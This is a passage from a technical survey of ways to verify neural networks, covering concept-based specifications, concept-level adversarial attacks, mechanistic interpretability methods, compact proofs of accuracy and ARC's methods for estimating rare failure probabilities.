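which requires wheels to be stronger than ears whenever the classifier chooses "truck". The language can also state that an image contains a concept, by requiring the concept to be stronger than a list of irrelevant ones.

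To check a specification, the user chooses a region of representations by setting a range for each number. A solver then searches the region for a point where the head predicts "truck" but ears are stronger than wheels. If it finds no such point, the specification holds for every image whose representation lies in the region. The head in this study is a single weighted sum for each class, and the map is also linear. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the mapped representation, but that length is the same for both concepts, so it cancels. The problem therefore consists of linear inequalities, and each check took at most a few seconds. The calculation doesn't involve the encoder, which is by far the largest part of the network.

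Whether a specification holds can depend on the region, as an example with two numbers shows. The numbers w₁ and w₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The head chooses "truck" when w₁ is at least w₂, and the strength of wheels minus that of ears is proportional to w₁ − 1.5w₂. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, this expression is −0.5, so the specification fails. If the region includes only points with w₁ above 0.7 and w₂ below 0.4, the expression is always more than 0.1 and the specification holds.

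### What the checks found on RIVAL-10

Mangal and colleagues tested Conspec on ResNet18, an image classifier that represents each image as 512 numbers. The images came from RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and ears. ResNet18 classified 96.7% of the test images correctly. The map to CLIP accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations of the test images.

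An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons such as "wheels > wings". The ten classes together gave 522 comparisons. Before trying any proofs, Mangal and colleagues measured how often each comparison held on test images of its class. The rates for trucks and cars were mostly high, except for comparisons involving text on trucks. The researchers then attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

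They tried three kinds of region. The first was the smallest box around the representations of all images that ResNet18 assigned to a class. The second left out the images ResNet18 had misclassified. The third used several smaller boxes, each for images that activated the network in a similar way. There were 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

For each specification, the solver calculated the largest violation, or how much stronger the wrong concept could become. Violations were smaller in the second region than in the first, and smallest in the smaller boxes. For trucks in the larger regions, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a high violation. Every specification held in three of the smaller boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, but each of those three contained only one point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold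 only in small regions, much like the local proofs for pixels.

Many of the violations may not correspond to any image. A box that allows each of 512 numbers to vary independently includes combinations the encoder never produces, and nobody knows how to describe exactly which combinations real images produce. Smaller boxes reduce the problem, but a new photograph is then more likely to fall outside them, where the proof doesn't apply.

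The meaning of the concepts is also uncertain. In one example, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly when given it directly, but also classified it as a ship when given ResNet18's representation through the map. Either ResNet18's encoder or the map had lost the information that distinguished the plane from a ship. Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only for the meaning the map gives to each concept.

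Their statistical check doesn't fully establish that the "wheels" direction represents wheels. It tests whether pictures of trucks score higher for wheels than for ears, and a direction that responded to trucks in general would also pass. Saralajew and colleagues found a similar problem when their bird models predicted wing concepts from the head. If the "wheels" direction partly represents looking like a truck, the specification above adds little to the classifier's own answer. To separate the two, testers would need images such as a truck with its wheels hidden.

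Even with a perfect map, these specifications would be limited in form. They require certain concepts to be strong when the classifier predicts "truck", but don't require it to predict "truck" when the image shows one. A classifier that never recognised a truck in fog could satisfy them all. Conspec can also express rules from concepts to classes, and Mangal and colleagues tried some, but their reported results concentrate on rules from classes to concepts.

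### Searching for violations of a concept rule

When a proof is out of reach, a search for counterexamples may still find faults. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for small changes to an image that make a network break a rule such as

red and octagonal ⟹ stop sign.

An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a small change to an image that alters the network's final output. It could succeed by making the network miss the colour red and therefore the stop sign, but this wouldn't break the rule. The proposed attack has to find an image that the network still detects as red and octagonal but no longer classifies as a stop sign.

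Dankworth and Schwalbe propose reading the concepts from the network itself rather than from CLIP. For each concept, they would train a small linear detector on a hidden layer without changing the rest of the network. They object that CLIP may confuse similar terms for things that look nearly alike, such as "circle" and "octagon", and that Conspec uses only one layer, though a network may represent simple shapes in earlier layers.

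The search needs a measure of how nearly the rule is broken, so they replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. With one standard choice, the truth of the rule is

1 − red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign).

If the network gives 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.9 for stop sign, the rule has a truth value of 0.93. An attack that lowers only the stop sign score to 0.1 reduces the truth value to 0.35. If the attack also lowers the red score to 0.1, the truth value returns to 0.93, even though the network has missed the sign. Existing attack software can use the gradient of this formula to search for an image that breaks the rule.

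Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of theirs, and that adding concepts to the rule can't enlarge the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. They expect this to make searches more efficient and the resulting images more useful for retraining. The proof doesn't establish either benefit, and a smaller set of successful outputs can also make attacks harder to find. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, though they plan tests on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and ImageNet.

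A person would still need to examine any counterexample found this way. The image may show a fault in the network's reasoning, or the octagon detector may have been wrong and the network right to reject the sign. If the search finds nothing, the rule may still fail on some image the search missed.

### When the formal set does not match the real condition

The main limit of all these proofs is that they hold only for the set or the concept map in the specification. The fog formula uses the same φ for every pixel, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, can drift across part of a sign, and scatters light from headlamps. A proof for every φ up to 0.5 does not cover images with these effects unless the formula also produces those images.

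The user can make the formula more realistic, for example by giving each region of the image its own fog density. But each new parameter enlarges the set, and the verifier may be unable to finish the proof. ISO/IEC notes that checking whether an answer stays stable requires knowing the expected answer beforehand. Somebody therefore has to decide at what fog density the classifier is allowed to stop recognising the sign, as with altered images in outside tests.

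The competition's traffic-sign benchmark shows that a pixel specification may have little to do with the conditions that matter. Its designers trained networks on German signs and tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs of the same types. One network correctly classified 96.5% of the German images, 88.2% of the Belgian ones and 81.5% of the Chinese ones. The specifications for this network concern small pixel changes to three German images. Even if a verifier proved all of them, the proofs wouldn't explain or prevent the lower accuracy on Belgian and Chinese signs.

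Supporters can answer that a formal specification at least makes its assumptions explicit. ISO/IEC calls specifications for environmental changes "proxy specifications", and developers can test how good a proxy is. For fog, they could photograph the same signs in clear and foggy weather, then check how often some setting of the formula reproduces the foggy photograph within a small error that the proof also allows. If it does for 95 of 100 pairs, the formula is a reasonable description of the fog on those days. But the 95% figure comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error and may not hold for fog in other places.

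## The case for recovering a trained network's algorithm and checking that

A verifier can push a set of inputs through a network without using any information about how the network reaches its answers, but then its bounds become loose or the number of cases becomes unmanageable. Some researchers therefore want to work out first which algorithm the network has learned. If they found that the traffic-sign classifier had learned to subtract a fixed penalty for each condition, nine checks would be enough for all 81 combinations, as they would be for a model designed to be additive.

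Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare it to the study of the mind, where scientists look for a level of description between brain chemistry and outward behaviour. A network is easier to study than a brain because researchers know every weight and can measure or change any internal value exactly, but they lack a short description of what these values do. Such a description helps with untested conditions only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what the model actually computes.

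### Copying a value from one run into another

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each step of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the step has the same effect as changing that part. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, in which they copy an internal value from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

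A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a network with three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, that adds three numbers without mistakes. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, then adds the third. Under this proposal, L3 holds S, L1 holds the third number and L2 has no effect.

For the input 1, 3, 5, the algorithm computes S = 1 + 3 = 4 and outputs 4 + 5 = 9. For 4, 5, 6, it computes S = 4 + 5 = 9 and outputs 9 + 6 = 15. If S is changed from 4 to 9 in the first run, the output should become 9 + 5 = 14. To test the network, a researcher runs it on 4, 5, 6 and records the value of L3, then runs it on 1, 3, 5 with the recorded value in place of L3's own. An output of 14 is evidence for the proposal that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, and any other output contradicts it.

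If the network and the algorithm agree for every possible pair of runs, S is an abstraction of L3. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which it gives the predicted output. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100%, because it may reach the right answers in some other way.

A confirmed abstraction greatly reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose each of the three input numbers can be anything from 0 to 99, which gives a million possible inputs. Suppose the weights also show that L3 receives only the first two numbers, L1 receives only the third, and L2 has no influence on the output. Calculating L3 for all 10,000 pairs shows whether it depends only on their sum, and calculating L1 for every third number takes another 100 steps. If L3 does depend only on the sum, the last step needs 19,900 checks, one for each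 combination of the 199 possible sums and 100 possible third numbers. Covering all million inputs therefore takes 30,000 small calculations.

Matching an algorithm's steps to neurons is harder in a large network, because one step may correspond to a pattern spread over many neurons and the number of possible matches is enormous. Stanford AI Lab suggests narrowing the search with probes, which are small models trained to predict a given quantity from a network's internal values. Another option is to also train the network on swapped values so that it learns the intended structure, but this doesn't recover the algorithm used by a network trained in the ordinary way.

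### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Geiger and colleagues include in the same theory, tests a whole explanation at once. The tester makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then measures how much the network's performance drops.

In the run on 1, 3, 5, the explanation implies that L3 depends only on the sum of the first two numbers. The tester can therefore replace L3 with its value from any input whose first two numbers add up to 4, such as 2, 2, 8. L1 can come from any input that ends in 5, such as 7, 0, 5, and L2 from any input at all. If the explanation is right, the output is still 9. Over many inputs, testers often summarise the result as

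loss recovered = (E_scrubbed − E_random) / (E_model − E_random),

where E_model is the average loss of the unchanged network and E_scrubbed the average loss after the replacements. E_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so that they have nothing to do with the correct answers. A result near 100% means that the replacements did almost no harm.

The replacement values come from other inputs because the more common ablation, setting a component to zero, can mislead. If a network had a backup component that took over whenever the main one output zero, setting the main component to zero would barely change the network's performance, so the component would look unimportant. A value from another input wouldn't trigger the backup, so performance would drop, showing that the main component matters.

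Because causal scrubbing usually compares averages, a high score does not show that the explanation identifies the inputs on which the network fails. Suppose one neuron handles two quantities and computes

(cx₁ + dx₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂.

If only the squares are useful, the last term is an error that is large when both quantities are large. An explanation can treat this term as noise and take its value from other inputs chosen at random. The average loss then stays about the same, but the errors move to the wrong inputs. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to know under which conditions a model fails.

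### How a wrong explanation can pass

More generally, these tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. Suppose that L3 in the adding network holds the sum of the first two numbers capped at 10, and L2 holds any excess. The output neuron adds L1, L2 and L3, so the network is always right. The proposal's claim that L2 has no effect is then false, but the swap between 4, 5, 6 and 1, 3, 5 still gives 14 because the first two numbers in each input add up to less than 10.

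If the tester uses only numbers from 0 to 5, L2 is always zero, and the false explanation passes causal scrubbing and every interchange intervention. Copying L3 from a run on 7, 8, 6, where it is 10, into the run on 1, 3, 5 would expose the error, because the network would output 15 whereas the explanation predicts 20. Anyone who relied on the explanation for larger numbers would ignore L2 and miss any fault in it.

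Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often explanations of small image networks fail on inputs close to those used to find them. Each explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly accounts for its behaviour. To find a circuit, they removed components one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit's scores stayed close to the full network's on sampled images. They then ran a copy of the circuit alongside the full network on the same input and used α,β-CROWN to bound the difference in their scores under every small change to the pixels.

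For a network that reads German traffic signs, only 27.6% of the circuits stayed close to the full network throughout these small regions. On three other image tasks, the figure ranged from 9.5% to 46.5%. Hadad and colleagues then used the verifier during the search and removed a component only if the circuit provably stayed close without it. All the resulting circuits passed and were hardly larger, averaging 29.6 components instead of 28.9 for traffic signs. But each search took about 17 minutes instead of a tenth of a second.

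The failures occurred under pixel changes far smaller than fog or darkness would cause, so a circuit's agreement with the network on sampled images is weak evidence that it will predict the network's behaviour under new conditions. The sampled circuits were not necessarily entirely wrong, since some may have lacked only one or two components.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations of a model without having to trust them. They write a program that calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, using the explanation to reduce the computation. They prove that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the explanation is wrong, the bound may be too low, but it is still true. At worst, it is vacuous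 (true but too weak to be useful), such as "at least 0% of the answers are correct".

The full proof consists of this general argument and a record of the program's run on one model. The record is by far the longer part, so the number of operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length. Running the model on every input is also a proof and gives the exact accuracy, but it is the longest proof. Gross and colleagues look for compact proofs, which are much shorter and still give a useful bound.

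Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single layer and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the right answer to each is obvious, so a specification for all inputs is easy to write. The models' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

Such a model gives each of the four numbers an attention weight. It averages the numbers' contributions using these weights and turns the result into a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The last number also affects the scores through a path that bypasses attention. The model outputs the answer with the highest score.

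Gross and colleagues examined one of 151 models closely, then confirmed the findings with measurements on all of them. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4 on average, so with the input 20, 50, 7, 48, the number 50 gets about 92% of the attention and 48 gets nearly all the rest. The model also copies what it attends to, because each number raises its own score more than any other number's. This fails for some numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of inputs contain no larger number.

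The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. The direct path also contributes very little. The recovered algorithm is therefore simply to attend to the largest number and copy it.

### One check for many inputs

The most accurate of the compact proofs uses the way attention combines numbers. Let m be the largest number in the input and k some wrong answer. The model prefers m to k if

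Σ_i w_i u_i > 0,

where w_i is the attention weight of the i-th number before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and u_i is the amount by which that number raises the score of m above that of k, with the direct path's contribution included. If we ignore position, each number adds its own term to this sum, much as each feature does in an additive model.

The sum for the input 50, 31, 8, 20 lies exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 31, 31, 20 and 50, 8, 8, 20. If both of those sums are positive, the one halfway between them must be positive too. Checking the two simpler inputs is therefore enough to show that the sum for the original input is positive, and the same two checks help to show this for many other inputs.

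As a result, the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few variants for how often the third number occurs. The program accounts for position by assuming the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64.

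The sub-cubic proof, which comes in 100 versions, is even shorter because it avoids going through all combinations of three. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the program can treat them together. It assumes that each has the most harmful copying effect of any number in the group. If the model is right even then, it is right for the whole group. Otherwise, the program counts the whole group as wrong. For the direct path, it similarly uses the worst contribution any last number could make.

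| Proof | What the program goes through | Average bound on accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | every input | 0.9992 | about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | combinations of three numbers | 0.9531 | about 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | combinations of two numbers | 0.702 | about 2²¹ (2 million) |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees that at least 95.3% of the answers are right. It leaves roughly 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The program certifies inputs group by group, so a developer could list the uncertified inputs and run the model on only those.

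Gross and colleagues could run the brute-force proof only for inputs of up to four numbers. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the computation it needs by more than 100 billion, but would multiply the cubic proof's by only about six. They also tested the technique on another 604 models with inputs of other lengths.

The sub-cubic bound is much weaker, and would be weaker still without a trick that relies on knowing how the parts of the model vary. Suppose a score has two parts. When the largest number is 30, the first part is 5 and the second lies between −3.1 and −2.9. When the largest number is 40, the first part is 1 and the second lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The total is at least 1.9 in both cases. But a program that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 1 − 3.1 = −2.1, because it combines the first part's value for 40 with the second part's value for 30.

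The program can avoid this by moving the average of the second part, −3 or 1, into the first. The first part then equals 2 in both cases and the remainder of the second is at least −0.1, so the program gets the correct minimum of 1.9. This trick raised the average sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

Bounds were also tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, even when the proofs had the same length. In the proofs where this was clearest, a measure of how strongly a single pattern dominated the model's attention accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Gross and colleagues therefore propose using such bounds to grade explanations.

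### Why small unexplained errors add up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly. In the models that find the largest number in a sequence, a 64 × 64 table determines how much attention each number gets, depending on the last number. One pattern in this table is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A program can keep the main pattern, treat the rest as an error of limited size, and still produce a useful bound.

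The table is a product of several smaller tables. If the program simplifies each of these separately, each error is small. But the program has no information about how the errors combine, so it must allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became vacuous.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and the explanation leaves 1,000 errors of up to 0.01 points each. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will typically be about 0.3, too small to change the answer. But if they all have the same sign, the total could reach 10. Unless we can explain why that doesn't happen, a proof has to allow for a total of 10, so it can't certify the answer.

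Depth makes the problem worse, because later layers can amplify earlier errors. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the limit for a chain of layers has the form

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + δ_l,

where ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, δ_l is the new error from that layer, and K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing difference. If every layer adds 0.01 and can double earlier errors, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. The actual error may stay tiny throughout.

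More research into a network would help if some regularity always explained why its errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that many cases have no short explanation that a person could understand. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, but an estimate would lack the certainty of a proof.

### Networks that combine permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to a task on which earlier researchers disagreed. There are 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The network receives two of them, x and y, and must output the single permutation z that has the same effect as applying both. There are therefore 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

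Two earlier groups had studied such networks with one hidden layer and proposed different algorithms. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the two algorithms as mutually inconsistent, although both appeared valid. They regard compact proofs as a promising way to judge between explanations, because a proof accounts for both an explanation's simplicity and its fit. Whether a network has only one correct explanation is a separate question.

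Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In the networks that fit their explanation, the score for an answer z depends approximately on a single permutation, x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where ⋆ means combining permutations and x⁻¹ undoes x. This permutation leaves every object in place exactly when z is the right answer. If the scores depended only on this permutation, the network would produce the same 120 scores, reordered, for every pair x and y, so a network that was right on one pair would be right on all 14,400.

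A real network only approximates the ideal one, so the program also calculates how far their scores can differ. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network, and these differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. As in the earlier proofs, an incorrect explanation can only weaken the bound.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, whose average accuracy was 100%. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. This small saving should grow with the number of permutations, because the computation required grows with the square of that number for the proof and with its cube for brute force. For about half of the networks, the proof's lower bound on accuracy was zero.

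The researchers inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not match the explanation. In some, for example, a quantity that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%. The proof thus helped identify networks the researchers did not understand, although all 100 gave the right answers.

One of the older explanations holds that each neuron responds identically to certain sets of permutations. A proof based on it gave a bound of zero for every network. The group that proposed this explanation had supported it with causal interventions, but Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

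A tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters, but a vacuous one may only mean that the program used needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that the older explanation is partly right, even though it produced no useful bound.

Yip and colleagues studied networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, and used this to bound the networks' error in linear time.

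### Attempts on language models

Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how a program could, in principle, build the proof from a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the internal values of many layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper tests this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The resulting bound was vacuous for the whole model but not for a single layer of the type that processes each word separately.

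Much of the error in the proof comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof uses only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error, but in an ordinary crosscoder the strongest one accounts for only 30% of the total on average. A penalty during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's internal values almost as well. A larger penalty raised it to 92% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 25%.

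The crosscoder also describes some layers much better than others. On a scale where 1 means that replacing a layer's values with the crosscoder's version does no harm, the first layer scored above 0.9 and the last only 0.13. A proof for the whole model would have to allow for all these errors and their growth from layer to layer.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more modest result, a limit on how far a more readable stand-in for a language model's layer can differ from the original. Researchers often read features from such stand-ins when they interpret a model. Ladner and Althoff collect the internal values produced by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, and enclose them in a region. They then use a verifier to calculate a limit that holds everywhere in that region, and search for bad cases to find how large the difference can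 actually become.

For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the limit in an early layer was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that the altered inputs caused in the model's internal values. In later layers the stand-ins matched the model less well, arguably too poorly for meaningful interpretation. The search also found larger differences in those layers, so loose limits can't fully explain the poorer match.

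Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind lowered its limit by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could confirm only two or three of the 20 strongest features as certain to remain among the strongest when the wording changed. The cause may be GPT-2 rather than the stand-in, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a synonym replaced a single word.

Ladner and Althoff also report verifying stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters and is the largest model they single out. The result concerns how well the stand-ins match individual layers, not the model's accuracy. To connect the proofs for separate layers, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region the next proof covers. In their GPT-2 example, the regions were still five times too small. The useful bounds on a whole network's accuracy,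 from Gross and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues, are all for one-layer networks.

Other work also starts with small parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a bounded region around it. One such finding is whether the same words keep the most attention throughout the region. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes a certificate for each block of a transformer and combines these into one for the whole model. The whole-model certificate summarises measurements from running the reassembled model.

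*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) considers whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a written program on every input in a stated range. A solver can check this if the circuit is small enough, and it returns a counterexample if the two differ. But attempts to find suitable circuits in trained networks failed, and the researchers built networks they could verify instead. That gives up the main attraction of recovering algorithms, which is that the approach could apply to models nobody designed for checking.

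## Whether to prove the worst case or estimate how often failures occur

Researchers disagree about whether an estimate, such as the one Gross and colleagues suggest for unexplained errors, can acceptably replace a proof. A proof rules out every failure on a stated set of inputs, but current tools often run out of time on large networks or return a bound too weak to use. Developers can act on an estimated failure rate, such as one in ten million uses, but the estimate can be wrong.

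The choice also depends on whether developers need to know if a model can fail at all or how often it fails. A verifier's counterexample shows that the model can fail, but not whether it will do so once in a hundred inputs or once in a trillion. For software that keeps aircraft from colliding, even one failure may be too many, so a proof that there are none is worth a lot of effort. A company whose chatbot answers a billion questions a day can expect some bad answers and needs to know how many.

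### Why random tests miss rare failures

If a model fails with probability p on each input, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, it takes about three million tests for this chance to reach 95%. The same formula gave the 59 correct answers needed to show an error rate below 5%.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more tests than observing one failure. With N tests and a true failure rate p, the relative standard error of the measured rate is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. Observing that many takes about 100 million tests if the rate is one in a million, and about 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

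Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times daily.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now aims for estimates that beat random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which knowledge of structure replaces samples. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three probabilities separately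 takes roughly three million.

The saving depends entirely on the three being independent. If a common cause makes them all true once in a billion inputs, the real probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a cause. ARC presumes independence unless an explanation of the network reveals a connection.

These explanations don't have to be readable. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, and that an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. By contrast, a person can check each part of an additive model or a recovered circuit.

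### Carrying a distribution through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, alternates weighted sums with a function such as ReLU, and each neuron receives every value from the previous layer. The width n is the number of neurons in each layer. The average is over all inputs made up of n independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

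The estimator describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, a series of numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The user chooses the highest order K to track.

At the input, the means are 0, the variances are 1 and every other cumulant is 0. The estimator updates the cumulants at each step of the network. The update is exact for weighted sums, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and similar rules hold for the higher orders. For ReLU, the estimator replaces the function with a series of polynomials and keeps only some of the terms, which introduces errors. The estimate is the set of means (the first-order cumulants) at the output.

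A small example shows where the errors come from. Take two neurons whose sums, z₁ and z₂, are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes the difference between these two outputs, which has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If this difference were normal, its average after another ReLU would be √0.682 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282, because the difference isn't normal. For instance, it is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

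Now suppose the last neuron adds 100 such differences and divides the total by 10, which leaves the variance unchanged. A sum of so many independent terms is nearly normal, so the estimate of 0.3294 is close to the true average of 0.3292. For the same reason, the method works best on wide networks.

A further difficulty appears in the formula for the covariance of two neurons after a function φ, assuming their sums Z_i and Z_j are jointly normal:

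Cov[φ(Z_i), φ(Z_j)] = Σ_{k≥1} (1/k!) c_k(i) c_k(j) Cov[Z_i, Z_j]^k,

where c_k(i) and c_k(j) are the coefficients of the polynomial series for the two neurons. Between different neurons, the covariance is typically of order 1/√n, or about 0.06 at width 256. Its square is about 0.004 and its cube 0.0002, so the estimator can drop the later terms. But when i = j, the covariance is the neuron's own variance, which is around 1, and its powers don't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of φ as well as φ itself. They also track one additional total when K is odd. When they left out both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider.

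### Theorem and tests

Running an input through a network of width n takes time of order n², because each layer has n² weights. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of ε², so it takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best estimator reaches an error of the same order in time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of order n.

The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The error is an average over random networks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular one. The theorem leaves out constant factors, which can decide the comparison at a given width. Wu and colleagues believe the result extends to ReLU, which isn't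 a polynomial.

They used ReLU in their main tests. They took the average over about 17 billion sampled inputs as the true value and measured compute by the number of arithmetic operations. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the estimator beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of over 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the estimator did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

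The method also looks better in operation counts than in running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. With K = 3, the estimator used about as many operations as sampling with 5,695 inputs. Sampling with that many inputs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The estimator's relative error was under 30% at probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times lower. It beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

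### Random weights and inputs with a known formula

These results don't yet apply to a trained classifier. The estimator works because most higher-order departures from a normal distribution are small in a wide random network. Training can make some of these departures important, and ARC says the estimator would have to be adapted to track them. ARC suggests giving it "advice" about which departures matter and updating that advice at every training step, but doesn't yet have a method for this.

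Two results give some evidence of how hard this step will be. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy results no longer hold once training has changed the weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) collects trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC has tried and failed to understand one with 432.

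Depth is a problem even for untrained networks. In June 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve its estimates for random networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, and acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows".

Another limitation is the need for a formula describing the inputs, which exists for normal random numbers but not for photographs of road signs. A developer could write a formula for fog, as they would for a proof, but would also need one for the scenes behind the fog. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only through examples as a key open challenge.

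### Rare outputs of small trained transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already tested estimators on trained models. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The inputs were sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn independently from a known distribution. The task was to estimate how often a model would give a particular next token the highest score.

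To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs from each of eight distributions. They then selected 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use the equivalent of only 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

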